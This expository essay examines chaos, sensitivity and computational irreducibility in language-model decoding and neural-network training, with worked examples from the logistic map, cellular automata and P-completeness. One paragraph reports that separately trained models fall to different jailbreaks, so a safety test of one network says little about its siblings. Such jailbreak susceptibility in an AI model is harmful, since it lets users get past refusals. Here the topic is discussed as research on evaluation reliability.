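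The argument is correct, but it also applies to a computer simulation of three bodies. The simulation's state consists of 18 numbers, three for each body's position and three for its velocity. With 64 bits per number, there are about 10 to the power 347 possible states, far fewer than the language model has. A simulation with a fixed time step and fixed precision must therefore eventually repeat, unless it first breaks down or a body flies out of range.

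The logistic map shows how drastic the effect of rounding can be. If a computer rounds to two decimal places after every step, the map with r = 4 goes from 0.30 to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00 and 0.00, and then stays at 0.00. The logistic map itself is still chaotic, but coarse rounding has replaced it with a different rule. A computer that keeps more digits follows the original map for longer.

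So the objection rules out strict chaos for everything a digital computer does, including the simulations people use to study chaos. It also concerns repetition after an enormous number of steps, so it doesn't determine how sensitive a text is over its first thousand tokens.

The digits in a three-body simulation, however, approximate positions that vary continuously. Their finiteness is a limitation of the computer, and adding digits improves the approximation. Tokens don't approximate anything finer. Their finiteness is part of the system, so more precise arithmetic doesn't create a word between "rain" and "snow".

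Generated text often starts repeating long before any counting argument requires it. Greedy decoding can fall into a loop that repeats a phrase or sentence until the length limit. Farid explains that each repetition makes the next more likely, because the repeated phrase becomes part of the model's input. The repeated token's lead in score over other tokens grows and then levels off. The chance of leaving the loop depends on this lead and the temperature. If the repeated token leads a single rival by a score of 5, the chance of leaving at that step is about 1 in 150 at a temperature of 1, but 1 in 22,000 at 0.5. In a run of GPT-2 at 0.55, the text entered two loops and left each after more than a hundred tokens.

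If the text keeps getting longer, the full input never returns to an earlier state, even in a loop. Repeating words don't prove a repeating state in any case, since Jones found chaotic loops with periodic text.

### When the wording changes and the answer doesn't

The exact wording of a long answer is hard to predict, but its content is often stable. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct answers to the same question, since Queens is part of the city. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that R1, given the same problem twice, reached the same final answer through derivations that differed token by token. One likely reason is that the prompt usually stays in the input at every step, so it keeps steering the text towards the same subject. In the three-body problem, the starting state is not fed back in at each step.

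Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured both kinds of stability. They put multiple-choice questions to five models ten times each at temperature zero. For GPT-4o, these are the shares of questions on which all ten runs agreed:

| Task | Same text | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
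| Humorous edits of names | 0% | 95.2% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |

Longer outputs tended to be less stable, as expected if each token brings another chance of a near tie. Some of the apparent changes in answers may be extraction errors, because Atil and colleagues used a program with many fixed rules to find the chosen option in the text. The models they tested are also old now, but newer ones still vary.

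Total scores usually vary less between runs than individual answers do. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of the same 1,540-question test at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models repaired software and proved the repairs correct. Across four repetitions, success rates stayed within a percentage point of their average, and with a specification supplied, only 4% to 6% of tasks succeeded in some repetitions and failed in others. But in one audit, Opus 4.8 passed 24% of cases every time, failed 28% every time, and gave mixed results on the remaining 49%. Someone who knew only its average pass rate of about 50% could forecast the next total well but would not know which cases belonged to which group.

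Answers change most when the evidence is finely balanced. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes a model that gave yes-or-no verdicts on 43 home videos. When it judged the videos again, the model changed its verdict on 16% to 37% of them, depending on the configuration. A parent would learn more from a few runs than from one, because a verdict that keeps changing is a sign that the case is close.

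## Sensitivity to small changes during training

A model's weights stay fixed while it writes a text, but training changes them at every step. Each new set of weights is the starting point for the next step, so a training run is an iterated map, like the logistic map but with up to billions of numbers in place of one. The update is

θ_next = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of weights, L is the network's error on the training examples and ∇L is the gradient. η is the step size, which engineers also call the learning rate. They usually use a different batch of examples at each step, which changes L, and they often change η during the run as well. But once they fix the batches, the step sizes, the starting weights and the details of the arithmetic, the run is deterministic.

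Whether a small difference between two runs grows depends on h, the curvature of the error along the line between them:

next difference = (1 − ηh) × difference

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1. In a valley where the curvature h is 5, each step halves the difference between the runs. On a ridge, where the error curves downwards and h is −5, each step makes the difference 1.5 times as large. In a very narrow valley where h is 25, each step also makes it 1.5 times as large, but reverses its sign because the runs overshoot the bottom.

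One weight is enough to show the effect of a ridge. The error (w² − 1)²/4 has valleys at w = 1 and w = −1 and a ridge at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.001 gets close to 1 after about 80 steps, while one that starts at −0.001 gets close to −1. The gap between them starts at 0.002, grows exponentially at first, and levels off near 2. If the runs start at 0.001 and 0.002 instead, the gap grows to about a quarter and then shrinks toward zero, because both runs end up in the same valley.

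### Networks with nine weights

Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, studied this sensitivity in very small networks trained with back propagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient. Each network had two inputs, two middle units and one output, with nine weights including the constants. The task was exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Few networks failed to learn it when their starting weights were drawn from between −0.5 and 0.5, or from a narrower range. When the range was widened to limits between ±2 and ±4, 5% to 50% of the networks failed to learn the task within 50,000 passes through the examples.

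To see which starting weights led to slow or failed learning, Kolen and Pollack varied two weights over a 200 by 200 grid and trained a network from each point. In parts of the grid, networks that started from neighbouring points took very different times to learn. They then used a simpler task, where the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, and sorted the final networks by the signs of their nine weights. As they refined the grid from steps of 0.2 to 0.000016, new detail kept appearing, and regions with different outcomes still interlocked in fractal-like patterns.

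Kolen and Pollack suggested a "many-body metaphor" for training, in which each solution attracts the weights as a planet attracts a passing particle. A particle among several planets need not take a simple path to any of them. Kolen and Pollack also noted that the borders between starting points that lead to different outcomes can be intricate without chaos, as they can be for a pendulum that is pushed periodically but doesn't move chaotically.

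The outcomes differ less than the maps suggest. Every network that learned the simpler task gives the same answers to all four possible inputs, whatever the signs of its weights. Some of the networks may differ only in which middle unit does which job. Kolen and Pollack thought their result didn't matter for engineers, who can copy a good set of weights exactly. But they concluded that scientists who base a theory on a trained network should publish its starting weights so that others can repeat the run.

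### Changing a single weight

Two training runs of a modern network usually differ in many ways at once, including starting weights, batches, random alterations to the training images and rounding. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) removed all of these differences to study one change at a time. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both to the end on identical batches with deterministic arithmetic. Without a change to the weights, the two networks stayed identical.

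Most of their tests used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To test whether the two trained networks were in the same valley, they averaged the networks' weights in different proportions, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, and measured the error of each mixture. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's error exceeds the average of the two networks' own errors, weighted in the same proportions. In the one-weight example, the solutions 1 and −1 both have an error of 0, but their average, 0, has an error of 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25.

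Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to create a high barrier between the two finished networks. A change made 0.5% of the way through, after about 125 of 25,000 steps, led to much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

These networks differed in more than the order of their units. Altıntaş and colleagues rearranged one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could, but this did not lower the barriers, although a better matching method might have. The networks' internal responses to the same pictures also differed. Combining two networks' outputs improved accuracy more when their internal responses were less alike, which suggests that they made partly different mistakes. Yet average accuracy was between 88% and 90% in every version of the experiment.

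Training was less sensitive in wider networks with fewer layers and in runs that increased the step size more slowly at the beginning. Combining the two reduced sensitivity further but did not remove the barriers that followed a change at the start of training.

Altıntaş and colleagues found that networks that had already learned one task were far more stable when trained on another. This fits the idea that sensitivity is greatest while the weights are still random. But longer original training did not always make language models more stable. They took versions of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training and trained each further on smaller tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most original training had the highest barriers. They speculate that it had become too closely fitted to its original data. Longer original training also sometimes reduced stability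 in OLMo, a model with a billion parameters.

### Does the difference grow exponentially?

Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither the distance between the two sets of weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, although the name "butterfly effect", which comes from chaos theory, suggests such growth. Sustained exponential growth would have been obvious, since an increase of only 0.1% per step would multiply a difference by about 70 billion over 25,000 steps.

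Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, concluded instead that runs separate exponentially at first and slowly later. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is training with random batches.) They calculated the full table of curvatures at every step, which was practical only for small networks and images of 16 by 16 pixels. From these tables they computed finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which were positive early in training and then fell towards zero. The distance between the networks kept growing even after they had reached their best accuracy.

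Herrmann and colleagues' exponents describe how infinitely small differences grow, whereas Altıntaş and colleagues followed networks that were a finite distance apart. Herrmann and colleagues also followed pairs of networks that started 0.1 apart. In their main examples the distance grew to about 1, which leaves little room for a long exponential phase. A formula that combines a steady drift with a random walk fitted these distances. With smaller initial changes, the results became erratic, probably because of rounding. So the evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from the calculated exponents.

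A short exponential phase could also be hard to see in the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues. If differences grew by 2% per step, they would grow a thousandfold in about 350 steps, only 1.4% of the run. The distance curves for initial changes of very different sizes were almost indistinguishable, which is some indirect evidence of rapid early growth, since slow growth would have kept the curves apart. Altıntaş and colleagues also used deeper networks than the other study and started with very small weight updates, which slow any growth at the beginning. Both studies nevertheless found that sensitivity is concentrated early in training and that later separation is not exponential.

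Herrmann and colleagues also claim that chaos is essential to learning. When they removed the part of each update that lay along directions of downward curvature, the networks learned much less. Removing the part along directions of upward curvature did little harm. But they use "chaotic" to mean only that small differences grow, and on a ridge, small differences grow in a single step. In the one-weight example, the same procedure would leave the weight stuck at 0.001, because it would remove the only movement that leads off the ridge. The experiment is good evidence that networks learn by moving off ridges, but it does not show that they need chaos in the stricter sense.

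### When the steps are too long

Differences can also grow in a valley if its curvature is above 2/η, where η is the step size, because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the last. For a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. The largest curvature at a given set of weights is called the sharpness, and a simple calculation suggests that training should fail if the sharpness exceeds this threshold.

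Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training usually continues after the sharpness reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to this threshold and then stayed close to it. When they reduced the step size, it rose again to the new, higher threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that the error goes up and down in this state but falls in the long run. They constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why its final sharpness is just below 2/η.

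In a small language model, Farid measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above the threshold of 2/η. The curvature along the direction in which the weights moved equaled the threshold, so a sharpness above 2/η does not by itself mean that training is about to fail.

The one-weight example shows what longer steps can do. Its valleys have a curvature of 2, so the threshold is a step size of 1. For typical starts near the valleys, the outcomes are:

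| Step size | What the weight does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at 1 or −1 |
| 1 to 1.24 | Alternates between two values, such as 0.81 and 1.12 |
| 1.24 to about 1.30 | Cycles through 4 values, then 8, then 16 and so on |
| About 1.30 to 2 | Moves chaotically at many step sizes and in cycles at others |
| Above 2 | Runs off towards infinity |

At a step size of 2, the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, so small differences triple on average at every step. The motion is also bounded and the rule never changes, so training can be chaotic in the strict sense. But this run never settles in a valley, so it learns nothing lasting.

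Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, found a similar series of period doublings when they added fine ripples to a smooth error curve. As the step size increased, chaos appeared inside each small dip before the steps were long enough to escape it. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) also reports positive Lyapunov exponents for a toy error function at some large step sizes and suggests that larger networks should behave similarly.

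In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023), networks trained on random data showed period doubling on the way to chaos, but the same type of network trained on real images from CIFAR-10 showed only dense bands of sharpness values. Batches and step sizes also change in ordinary training. Many engineers shrink the steps towards the end, as Altıntaş and colleagues did, so that the weights can settle.

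### The border between success and failure

Training fails if the steps are large enough to send the weights towards infinity. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped where this happens for a network with one middle layer of 16 units and 272 weights. The map's axes were the step sizes for the first and second layers' weights. Each of its 4,096 by 4,096 points represented a training run of 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps, and all runs had the same starting weights and data.

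The border between successful and failed training was a fractal. Sohl-Dickstein doubled the magnification about 50 times and kept finding new detail until the computer reached the limit of its numerical precision. The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a single training example and one with random batches. A smooth curve has a dimension of 1 and an area has a dimension of 2. Sohl-Dickstein's borders had fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for similar borders in the type of network behind chatbots.

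The Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, also gets its border from repeating a formula. For each complex number c, one starts from z = 0, repeatedly replaces z with z² + c and checks whether the result stays bounded. Training repeats a much longer formula, but the formula need not be complicated to produce a fractal. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a cosine wave to a simple error function is sufficient if the wave is strong enough to create bumps.

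An engineer who picks step sizes on this border can't predict whether training will succeed without running it. Away from the border, small changes to the step sizes don't affect whether training succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein points out that parts of the border are not fractal. If the first layer's step size is tiny, only the second layer learns, and an exact formula describes what happens. The border matters in practice because the best step sizes are often close to it. But knowing which step sizes work doesn't tell us what the trained network has learned.

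### Can better precision fix the outcome?

Ly and Gong argue in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) that training is even less predictable than a chaotic system. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same destination. In the one-weight example with short steps, nearby positive starting points lead to 1 and negative ones to −1, so knowing the sign is enough to predict the destination. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead somewhere else.

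Ly and Gong first demonstrated this in a network with two middle units and four weights. If both units start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. At a step size of 2.5, the weights can move chaotically while the units remain identical. Runs that start with nearly identical units usually approach this chaotic motion, but at some points they move away from it and end up elsewhere. The chance that an error of size ε in the starting weights changes the destination was roughly proportional to ε^0.0126. Halving that chance would require an error almost 10²⁴ times smaller. With a smooth border between basins, halving the error would be enough.

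They also trained a 12-layer image classifier on handwritten digits after corrupting half of the labels. From a grid of 255 by 255 starting points, it reached 1,772 destinations, distinguished by which units in the last hidden layer had shrunk to nothing. Over ten orders of magnitude, smaller changes to the starting weights were not measurably less likely to lead to a different destination. When they flipped the least significant bit of individual starting weights in another test, only 60.7% of the runs reached the original network's destination.

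Ly and Gong conclude that even someone with perfect knowledge of the starting weights could not always use a finite calculation to predict where training would lead. This claim is idealised because it assumes weights with infinitely many digits and training that never ends, unlike any actual run. Part of their test used deterministic arithmetic, so anyone with the same bits and program could have reproduced those results exactly.

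The destinations may also differ less than the number 1,772 suggests. Two networks can have different inactive units and still classify digits equally well. Ly and Gong report that accuracy stays close to its best across runs, even at the step size where they found riddled basins. Their task was also unusual, since half of the labels were unreliable. The experiment is strong evidence that the final weights are hard to predict even from precise starting weights, but weaker evidence about how the networks behave.

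### What changes from one run to another

A training run's seed is the number that determines its random choices of starting weights and batches. Runs with different seeds get different test scores, but the differences can look more important than they are. Suppose a test of 10,000 pictures includes 1,000 difficult ones, and each new network has an even chance of classifying any difficult picture correctly, independently of the others. The number of difficult pictures a network gets right then has a standard deviation of about 16, or 0.16 percentage points of the test score. One network can therefore easily beat another by 0.3 points even if they would do equally well on an unlimited supply of new pictures.

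Keller Jordan found in 2023 that most of the variation in test accuracy between training runs of image classifiers came from chance, because the test set was a limited sample of pictures. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on the distribution that the pictures came from. Training many networks and keeping the one with the highest test score would therefore improve accuracy on new pictures very little.

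*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeatedly fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) while changing only the random seed. The scores varied about twice as much as expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. Independent luck on individual questions can't cause more variation than that choice does, so some seeds probably produced models that were better at the task.

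In other cases the seed has a small effect compared with the data. *ReScraper* (2026) reports five runs of a 400-million-parameter model on each of two sets of web text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The worst run on the better data scored higher than the best run on the other data.

Networks with equal test scores can still behave differently on inputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if we removed unit B from the small network with units A, B and C, and made C repeat A's output, the network would give the same answers to 31 of the 32 possible inputs. Its answer would differ only when all five inputs are 1. If that case never appears in the training or test data, two training runs could produce these two networks, and their scores would be the same.

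In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that billion-parameter models trained separately on the same data differed in which requests they refused. Repeating a run with the same seed gave barely closer agreement than using a new one. Small differences in hardware, software and rounding can therefore matter almost as much as new starting weights, and a safety test of one network gives only limited evidence about another trained with the same recipe.

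### Language models that drift apart and come together

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds at several stages of training. At first, all the models gave every possible next token almost the same probability. Their predictions then became much more alike, moved sharply apart, and slowly became more alike again. This pattern is more complicated than the one chaos would suggest, in which the models move apart and stay apart.

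Larger models came to agree faster in the last phase, while the smallest never did. Models also agreed more on common tokens and words such as "the" and "of" than on rare tokens and words that carry more of the meaning. A plausible reason is that the training data contains more evidence about common words, so the random start matters less for them.

This compares only outputs, and the weights may remain far apart even when the outputs agree. Still, it shows that the weights can be sensitive to small changes without the networks' behaviour growing more different. The early drift towards similar guesses and the later separation also recur across seeds, so researchers can study them without predicting any particular set of weights.

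Researchers need many training runs to study this sensitivity, and these are expensive. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs in *PolyPythias*. Together with five existing runs, they cover ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers can also use the collection to identify outliers, runs that go differently from the others of their size. A researcher with only one run could mistake an outlier for the normal case.

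### Does complexity make training opaque?

Stein and Raidl argue that learning opacity comes from properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. They cite sensitivity to how training starts, and feedback, in which every weight affects the gradient that then changes every weight. They also point to the influence of the training data and its order. They conclude that some opacity may be impossible to remove because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn.

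Stein and Raidl's evidence for sensitivity to initial conditions comes from changing the strategy for choosing the initial weights, such as the width of the bell curve the weights are drawn from, rather than from tiny differences between weights. They say that this strategy matters more than the exact initial values. In one of their examples, a network learns with one width and fails to learn with another. In another example, the choice of strategy changes the test error by up to 12 percentage points. They count these as small changes because only a parameter of the distribution differs.

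However, changing that parameter alters all the weights at once. This is more like changing the growth rate r in the logistic map than moving the starting point from 0.51 to 0.52. A system, such as an oven with a thermostat, can respond strongly to a change in such a setting without being chaotic.

Stein and Raidl's main example of sensitivity, the effect of the bell curve's width, is also one of the better understood parts of training, thanks to work on random networks by Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues. But Stein and Raidl are right that engineers have few general rules for choosing a starting strategy and often have to guess.

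The experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues provide the argument's missing evidence about tiny differences, but they support only part of the argument. They show why nobody can tell in advance which valley a new network will end up in. Accuracy hardly varied, so they don't show that broad features of training are equally unpredictable. Wider networks and a slower increase in step size made training more stable without lowering accuracy, which casts doubt on the claim that reducing sensitivity must fundamentally change how networks learn.

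Stein and Raidl grant that people who study training, unlike meteorologists, have access to the exact system. They therefore claim only that sensitivity limits "pragmatic understanding". This is the ability to see the typical consequences of a choice without calculating them, and to use that knowledge to control the result.

If understanding includes foresight, then sensitivity contributes to opacity, because an engineer who can't anticipate the effect of a choice lacks some understanding. That definition is reasonable for engineering, where people want to know what to do before they pay for a training run. But a researcher can also explain a run afterwards. Unlike a meteorologist, who can't rerun yesterday's weather, she can return to a saved set of weights, change one thing, repeat the rest exactly and see what difference the change makes, as Altıntaş and colleagues did.

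The argument about feedback has a similar weakness. Stein and Raidl think feedback may be why researchers lack a manageable theory of how individual weights change. Without such a theory, researchers have to rely on experiments, which bring the usual problems of statistics, such as biased designs and vague concepts. But feedback alone doesn't rule out a simple theory. Two stars orbiting each other constantly change each other's motion, and Newton's laws still give their orbits exactly.

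The best case for sensitivity to data is an experiment in which researchers changed one training picture too slightly for the eye to notice. The retrained network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test pictures, so inspecting the data by eye is not enough to predict the result. But the researchers had calculated the change to have this effect, as with adversarial inputs, so the effect could be calculated.

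Stein and Raidl identify real obstacles to predicting what training will do, but give no reason to think the obstacles are permanent. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless people build networks to be interpretable from the outset. But they also suggest borrowing from the study of natural complex systems, where scientists often make progress by describing a system at a coarser level than its individual parts.

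## Computational irreducibility

Sensitive dependence makes a system hard to predict when its starting state isn't known exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in a 1985 article, and at length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, that many processes can't be predicted by a shortcut even when the starting state is known. Finding out what they will do in a million steps requires working through a million steps. He called this property computational irreducibility and later applied the idea to trained neural networks.

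### Two rules that differ in one entry

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 256 possible rules. The answers, read as a binary number, give each rule its name. Rule 30 is 00011110, and Rule 158 differs from it only in the first answer:

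| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the starting row has a single 1 and endless 0s on both sides. Row 1 is 111 under both rules, because 001, 010 and 100 all give 1. For row 2, the combinations from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. Rule 30 turns these into 11001 and Rule 158 turns them into 11101. The first few rows are:

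| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, note that the even rows of Rule 158 repeat 1110 and end with an extra 1, so row 1,000 is 1110 written 500 times, followed by 1. They saw no comparable description for Rule 30. Computing Rule 30's row 1,000 cell by cell takes 3 + 5 + … + 2,001 applications of the rule, or 1,002,000 in all.

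### What "no shortcut" means

This contrast is surprisingly hard to turn into a definition. For any single row, the fastest program already contains the answer and prints it, so the definition has to concern one program that works for every row. Speed also depends on the computer. A Turing machine, the simple theoretical computer mathematicians use for such questions, reads and writes symbols on a tape. With one tape it needs about n² steps to check whether a word of n letters is a palindrome, but with two tapes it needs only about n.

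Wolfram's claim that one has to go through all the earlier states is too strict if taken literally. A program could simulate Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back in the last row. This would not be a shortcut, even though the program would never write down the automaton's own intermediate rows.

Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for programs that follow nearly the same path. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n. Another program approximates this simulation if, on its way to row n, it produces a series of intermediate results from which a fixed second program can recover rows 1, 2, 3 and so on. Recovering row n may take F(n) steps, where

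F(n) / (T(n)/n) → 0 as n → ∞

T(n)/n is the average time the simulation spends on a row, so the time needed to recover a row must become negligible compared with the time needed to simulate it. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes all its rows approximates the simulation in this sense.

They then prove that no program can predict an irreducible automaton more than a constant factor faster than the fastest step-by-step simulation. They take any program that seems faster and, as it produces intermediate results, convert them into the automaton's rows. With these conversions, the program becomes a step-by-step simulation and takes almost no longer to run, so the original can't have been much faster than the fastest simulation.

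The definition has a flaw when applied to Rule 30. A row has about 2n cells, and T(n)/n also grows in proportion to n, so the second program doesn't have time to rewrite a whole row. The program that swaps 0s and 1s would therefore not count as an approximation, and its existence would make Rule 30 reducible. Zwirn and Delahaye's more general definition also covers questions with short answers, such as the value of the middle cell in row n, and the flaw doesn't arise for these.

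They did not prove that any particular process is irreducible. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the logistic map with a limited number of digits. By their own test, at least two of these are reducible. One can reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ from 2 with nine squarings and five doublings instead of 999 doublings. With the fast multiplication method that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2019, computing 2ⁿ this way takes roughly n log n steps, while writing out every power up to 2ⁿ takes about n². The logistic map with a fixed number of digits eventually repeats, so a program that contains the cycle can jump ahead any distance.

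Mathematicians know that some computations have no large shortcuts. Some functions can't be computed in n² steps, where n is the length of the input, but can be computed in about n² log² n. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that, as a result, no method can speed up a universal machine (one that can run any program) by more than a factor of about log² n for every program. It is hard to prove anything similar about one simple rule run from one simple starting state.

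Under another definition, from Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), a process is irreducible only if the shortest program that produces its output from its input is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process itself is such a program and doesn't get longer as it runs, so no process that runs for long can meet this condition. Rule 30, for example, has eight entries whether one wants row 10 or row 10 million. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites a finding by Reisinger and colleagues that irreducibility seems to depend on how people represent a problem. If so, irreducibility may partly describe our methods rather than the process.

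A long failure to find shortcuts is also weaker evidence that none exist than it used to seem. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists several conjectures about the difficulty of computational problems, all disproved within a few weeks in October 2026. One was that checking whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. A new algorithm takes about n^1.9992, which would save about 1% for a list of a million numbers if everything else were equal. This is a shortcut mathematically but hardly one in practice, and "substantially less work" can mean either.

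### P-completeness and Rule 110

The closest established notion to computational irreducibility comes from parallel computing. A problem is in the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NC if a computer with many processors can solve it in a number of rounds that is at most some fixed power of the logarithm of that length. For an input of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is only about 20.

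Rule 90 is an automaton with a shortcut of this kind. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. After two steps, each cell depends in the same way on the cells two places to its left and right. After four steps, it depends on the cells four places away, and the pattern holds for every power of 2. A computer can therefore cover 1,000 steps in six jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, whatever the starting row.

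A problem in P is P-complete if there is an easy way to translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. In 1997 Cristopher Moore wrote in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* that it is "believed but not known" that P contains problems outside NC. If the belief is right, solving P-complete problems involves long chains of steps that extra processors can't shorten much.

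In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved that this simple rule can simulate any Turing machine whose program and data are encoded in the starting row. People first assumed that the simulation took exponentially many steps, as Cook (2009) recalls in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*. A computation of 100 steps might then take the automaton 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and anyone could skip nearly all of them by running the original machine. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) ruled out this shortcut by showing that the number of steps grows only as a power of the original number. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

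A computer can simulate Rule 110 four steps at a time by using a table with 4,096 entries that lists, for every pattern of 12 cells, the state of the middle four cells four steps later. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far when it infers that Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence "without shortcuts". P-completeness doesn't rule out larger savings either. Moore points out that even if P and NC differ, a method might still reduce the number of rounds from t to a smaller power of t, as one method does for a model of how particles clump into branching clusters.

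P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows. It shows that some rows encode difficult computations, but not that the row with a single 1 does. This leaves a large gap between P-completeness and irreducibility, because some rows are easy to predict. Under Rule 110, for example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s forever.

Whether P and NC differ appears to have remained an open question in early December 2026, despite a year of major results in complexity theory. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, October 2026) includes the condition "unless P = NC". *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 3 December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the better-known question of whether P equals NP as unsolved. An earlier post on the same blog explains that the November proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations that use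 only addition and multiplication, provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

### Chaotic but easy, orderly but hard

The exact formula for the logistic map at r = 4 is a shortcut through chaotic motion. If the starting value x₀ equals sin²θ, one step gives 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

The formula still requires a precise starting value. Because sin² repeats every half-turn, each doubling discards the leading binary digit of θ/π, so predicting step 1,000 requires about 1,000 binary digits, or 300 decimal ones, plus a few for the accuracy of the answer. Someone who knows the starting value exactly can calculate these digits and skip the intermediate steps.

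Something similar happens in Rule 90, which has no continuous quantities. Flipping one cell in its starting row changes 64 cells 1,000 steps later, some of them 1,000 places away, but six jumps are enough to predict them all.

The opposite combination also occurs. Moore studied a three-dimensional grid in which each cell takes the majority value among itself and its six neighbours. This rule tends to erase small disturbances, since a lone 1 among 0s disappears at the next step. Moore nevertheless built logic circuits in it. A wire is a trough of 0s between walls of 1s, and each cell in the trough has three 1s in its neighbourhood, one short of a majority. When one trough cell turns to 1, the next cell has four 1s in its neighbourhood and also turns to 1, so a signal travels down the wire. Where three wires meet, the central cell acts as an AND gate if two of its neighbours are already 1,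 because it then needs signals from two wires to reach a majority. If three are already 1, it acts as an OR gate, because one signal is enough.

Predicting such circuits is P-complete, and Moore's proof doesn't depend on small differences growing exponentially. A signal can change the circuit's output, but it moves at one cell per step. The cells it turns on stay on, and all the cells stop changing once the signals have finished.

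Moore conjectured that the two-dimensional version would be easy to predict because wires in a plane can't pass over one another. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson showed that it is P-complete too. They got signals to cross by encoding true and false in their timing, with a false signal arriving two steps later than a true one. Yet on a finite grid whose opposite edges join, the system is far from chaotic. Every run ends in a fixed pattern or alternates between two patterns, and on a grid of n by n cells it gets there within a number of steps proportional to n².

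The two obstacles also need different remedies. Better measurements help with chaos, but irreducibility remains even for someone who knows every digit of the starting state, so it requires more computing power instead. A system can have both obstacles, and people then easily confuse them.

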